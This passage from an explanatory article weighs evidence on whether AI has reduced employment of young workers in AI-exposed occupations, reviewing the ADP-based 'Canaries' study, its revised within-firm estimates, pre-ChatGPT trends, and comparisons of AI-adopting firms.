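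The data can do little to distinguish between the two accounts. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35 percent graduates, so the quintile offers no comparison for software development or accounting. The adjusted estimate has to rely on exposed occupations with few graduates and on assumptions about the rest, which is one reason it is so imprecise.

The researchers also looked separately at occupations with many and few graduates. Where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with only small differences by AI exposure, which looks like a general problem for graduates. Where fewer than 30 percent have degrees, employment for workers up to age 30 grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed. A weak market for graduates can't easily explain this gap, so it is some of the better evidence that AI exposure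 itself has an effect.

National data also cast doubt on the idea of a slump confined to graduates. Ozimek and Goldschlag found that the share of young people with jobs has fallen slightly more among those without degrees.

### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in AI-exposed occupations started rising in early 2022, then leveled off after ChatGPT's release. Using more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, they also found that 2021 and 2022 graduates were less likely than earlier classes to take the most exposed jobs, and that this shortfall began months before the release. The same graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, so AI exposure may not explain the shortfall. Three of the five authors are affiliated with Brynjolfsson's own lab.

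ADP's records show an earlier change as well. In the panel that starts in 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed quintile moved relative to the least exposed quintile in three stages:

- from 2018–2019 to mid-2020, it rose by about 13 points, as office workers kept their jobs and many others lost theirs
- from mid-2020 to November 2022, it fell by about 13 points, back to where it had started
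- from November 2022 to June 2026, it fell by about another 17 points

Of the 30-point fall, 13 points reversed the pandemic boom and 17 took exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped at that level. The fall went on for more than three years, so a return to normal after the pandemic can't fully explain it.

But the figures don't show a break in November 2022 either. Exposed occupations fell behind by an average of about 0.45 points a month in the 29 months before ChatGPT's release (13/29) and about 0.40 points a month in the 43 months after it (17/43). AI could account for all of the last 17 points only if its effect began just as the pandemic effect ran out and widened the gap at nearly the same pace. That is possible, but a cause already present in 2021, such as remote work, would require less of a coincidence.

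The employment gap's steady growth also counts somewhat against an AI explanation, because the technology has improved faster and faster. According to Frank and colleagues, the length of task that leading models can complete with 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 and has doubled about every three months since 2024. This evidence against AI is weak, though, because companies may take years to reorganize around new tools.

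Because the decline has continued, the researchers think its cause is more likely to be lasting changes that affect young people than the business cycle. AI is one candidate, and they also name remote work and disrupted schooling. Disrupted schooling could widen the gap for years even if AI had no effect. Workers who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 were mostly in college or already working when the pandemic began. Those who were 22 to 25 in June 2026 were about 16 to 19 in mid-2020, so many of them missed normal classes in high school. The gap's continued growth is therefore good evidence against interest rates as the cause, but not against every alternative to AI.

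Employment losses among young workers are largest in occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude. This also points to AI as the cause, since none of the rival explanations obviously predicts it.

### Comparing workers within the same firm

If a bank freezes all hiring because of high interest rates, employment of its young analysts will fall, and so will employment of its young cleaners. To remove such shocks, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposure quintiles within each firm. For one age group at a time, they estimate

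log(expected employment) = a(firm, quintile) + b(firm, month) + γ(quintile, month)

The first term accounts for each firm's usual mix of jobs, and the second accounts for anything that changes employment by the same proportion throughout the firm in a given month. The remaining term, γ, is the change in a quintile's employment since November 2022 relative to the least exposed quintile at the same firm. The researchers use a Poisson regression, which can handle firms that have no workers in a quintile in some months.

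For example, a firm might have 100 young workers in the most exposed quintile and 100 in the least exposed. If both groups fall to 90, the second term absorbs the decline and γ is zero. If only the most exposed group falls to 90, γ is log(0.9), or about −10.5 log points.

The first version of the Canaries paper took its headline figure, a 13 percent relative decline, from this regression. The result for the most exposed quintile has weakened since the researchers changed how they process the data, even though the new version adds almost a year of data, during which the unadjusted gap grew.

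| Workers aged 22 to 25, log points | Most exposed quintile | Fourth quintile |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version, original filters | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026 version, original filters | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026 version, looser filters | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

The original filters keep only firms with at least 10 young workers in every month and enough workers in each quintile. The looser filters let in many smaller firms, which makes the estimates more precise.

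The old headline estimate of −11.7 log points should no longer be quoted as a current finding. The new estimate has a p-value of 0.26 under the same filters, so a difference at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if there were no real decline. This doesn't prove the old estimate wrong, because the new 95 percent confidence interval, roughly −15 to +4 log points, still includes it. But a result that depends on how researchers fill in missing job codes and convert between classifications was always less certain than the headline suggested. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that this sensitivity raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

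The decline in the fourth quintile has held up, and it is now larger than the decline in the fifth. This is evidence that the gap isn't only due to some firms doing badly. It is also slightly odd if AI is the cause, since one would expect the largest decline where exposure is greatest. The largest occupations in the fourth quintile, across all ages, include sales managers, operations managers and production supervisors. Software developers, accountants and customer service representatives, who feature in most accounts of AI and jobs, are in the fifth.

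For the most exposed quintile, the decline within firms is roughly a third of the overall gap. Much of the rest probably comes from differences between firms, because those that employ many young people in exposed jobs are growing more slowly in general, although the two calculations use different samples. High interest rates could slow a software company's growth. AI could too, if the company decided it needed fewer people of every kind. In that case, the regression would remove part of AI's effect along with the effects of other causes of slower growth.

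The regression also doesn't control for shocks that affect some jobs at a firm more than others. If the bank responds to high rates by hiring fewer analysts but keeps replacing its cleaners, the loss of analysts still appears in γ.

In the February 2026 note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same method to address the objection about timing. After adjusting for firm-wide changes, they found that the decline became significant only in 2024, and they conceded that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier losses. A 2024 start fits an AI explanation much better, since companies had business versions of the tools by then. But that finding comes from the older data processing, and the estimate for the most exposed quintile has since become less certain.

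### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

A better test would compare two similar accounting firms, one that has adopted AI and one that hasn't. Both would face the same interest rates and recruit from the same graduates. Canaries can't make this comparison because the employers in its data are anonymous. ADP knows who its clients are, so in principle it could add a measure of AI adoption before sharing the records.

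As a substitute, the researchers compared states by their use of Claude and found that the decline was sharpest where use was heaviest. Technology hubs could explain this pattern, but they are probably not the whole reason for the differences across the country. In a regression by region, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles was about 25 points in both the West and the Northeast, compared with 16 in the South and 14 in the Midwest. But the Northeast has a large financial industry, so interest rates could have played a part there. State averages also can't show whether the employers that use Claude are the ones hiring fewer young people.

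Even with firm names, comparing adopters with other firms would have problems. Companies that buy AI may already be cutting costs or growing faster than their competitors. A firm that stops hiring in anticipation of AI would count as a non-adopter. And if graduates turned away by one firm find jobs at another, the second firm's growth would make the first firm's decline look worse than it is.

Several studies have tried this approach with other data. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use in Denmark to government employment records. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet's summary, AI had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and workplaces that adopted it showed no change in job creation or job losses. Early-career employment did fall in Denmark, but comparing adopters with others gave no evidence that AI was the reason. The study covers only the first two years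 after ChatGPT's release, when AI tools were much weaker than they are now.

Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found something much closer to the ADP pattern in American résumés and job postings. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised jobs integrating generative AI into the business. From 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer juniors, not because more left or were promoted. This is probably the best evidence from adoption data that AI explains the gap, but firms that advertise such jobs are unlikely to be typical. Frank and colleagues point out that junior employment in the same data had already begun levelling off relative to senior employment in mid-2022.

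Newer studies mostly find little effect. Frank and colleagues describe a second round of Danish data in which almost everyone at workplaces that supported chatbots used them, again with no measurable effect on earnings. An American survey linked to administrative records found slightly higher wages and no loss of employment in occupations that use AI more, and studies of job postings found no drop in hiring where adoption is highest. Results for whole occupations or firms could still hide a loss of entry-level jobs, as ADP's total for all ages does.

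Part of the disagreement may come from how each study identifies adopters. Counting advertisements for AI specialists misses companies whose staff use a chatbot, while a survey can count someone who tried one twice as an adopter. Kharazian and colleagues at the Ramp Economics Lab use what firms spend on AI, which at least separates companies that spend heavily on it from those that barely use it. Linking such spending data to payroll records with workers' ages could show whether the heaviest users are also the firms that have stopped hiring 23-year-olds.
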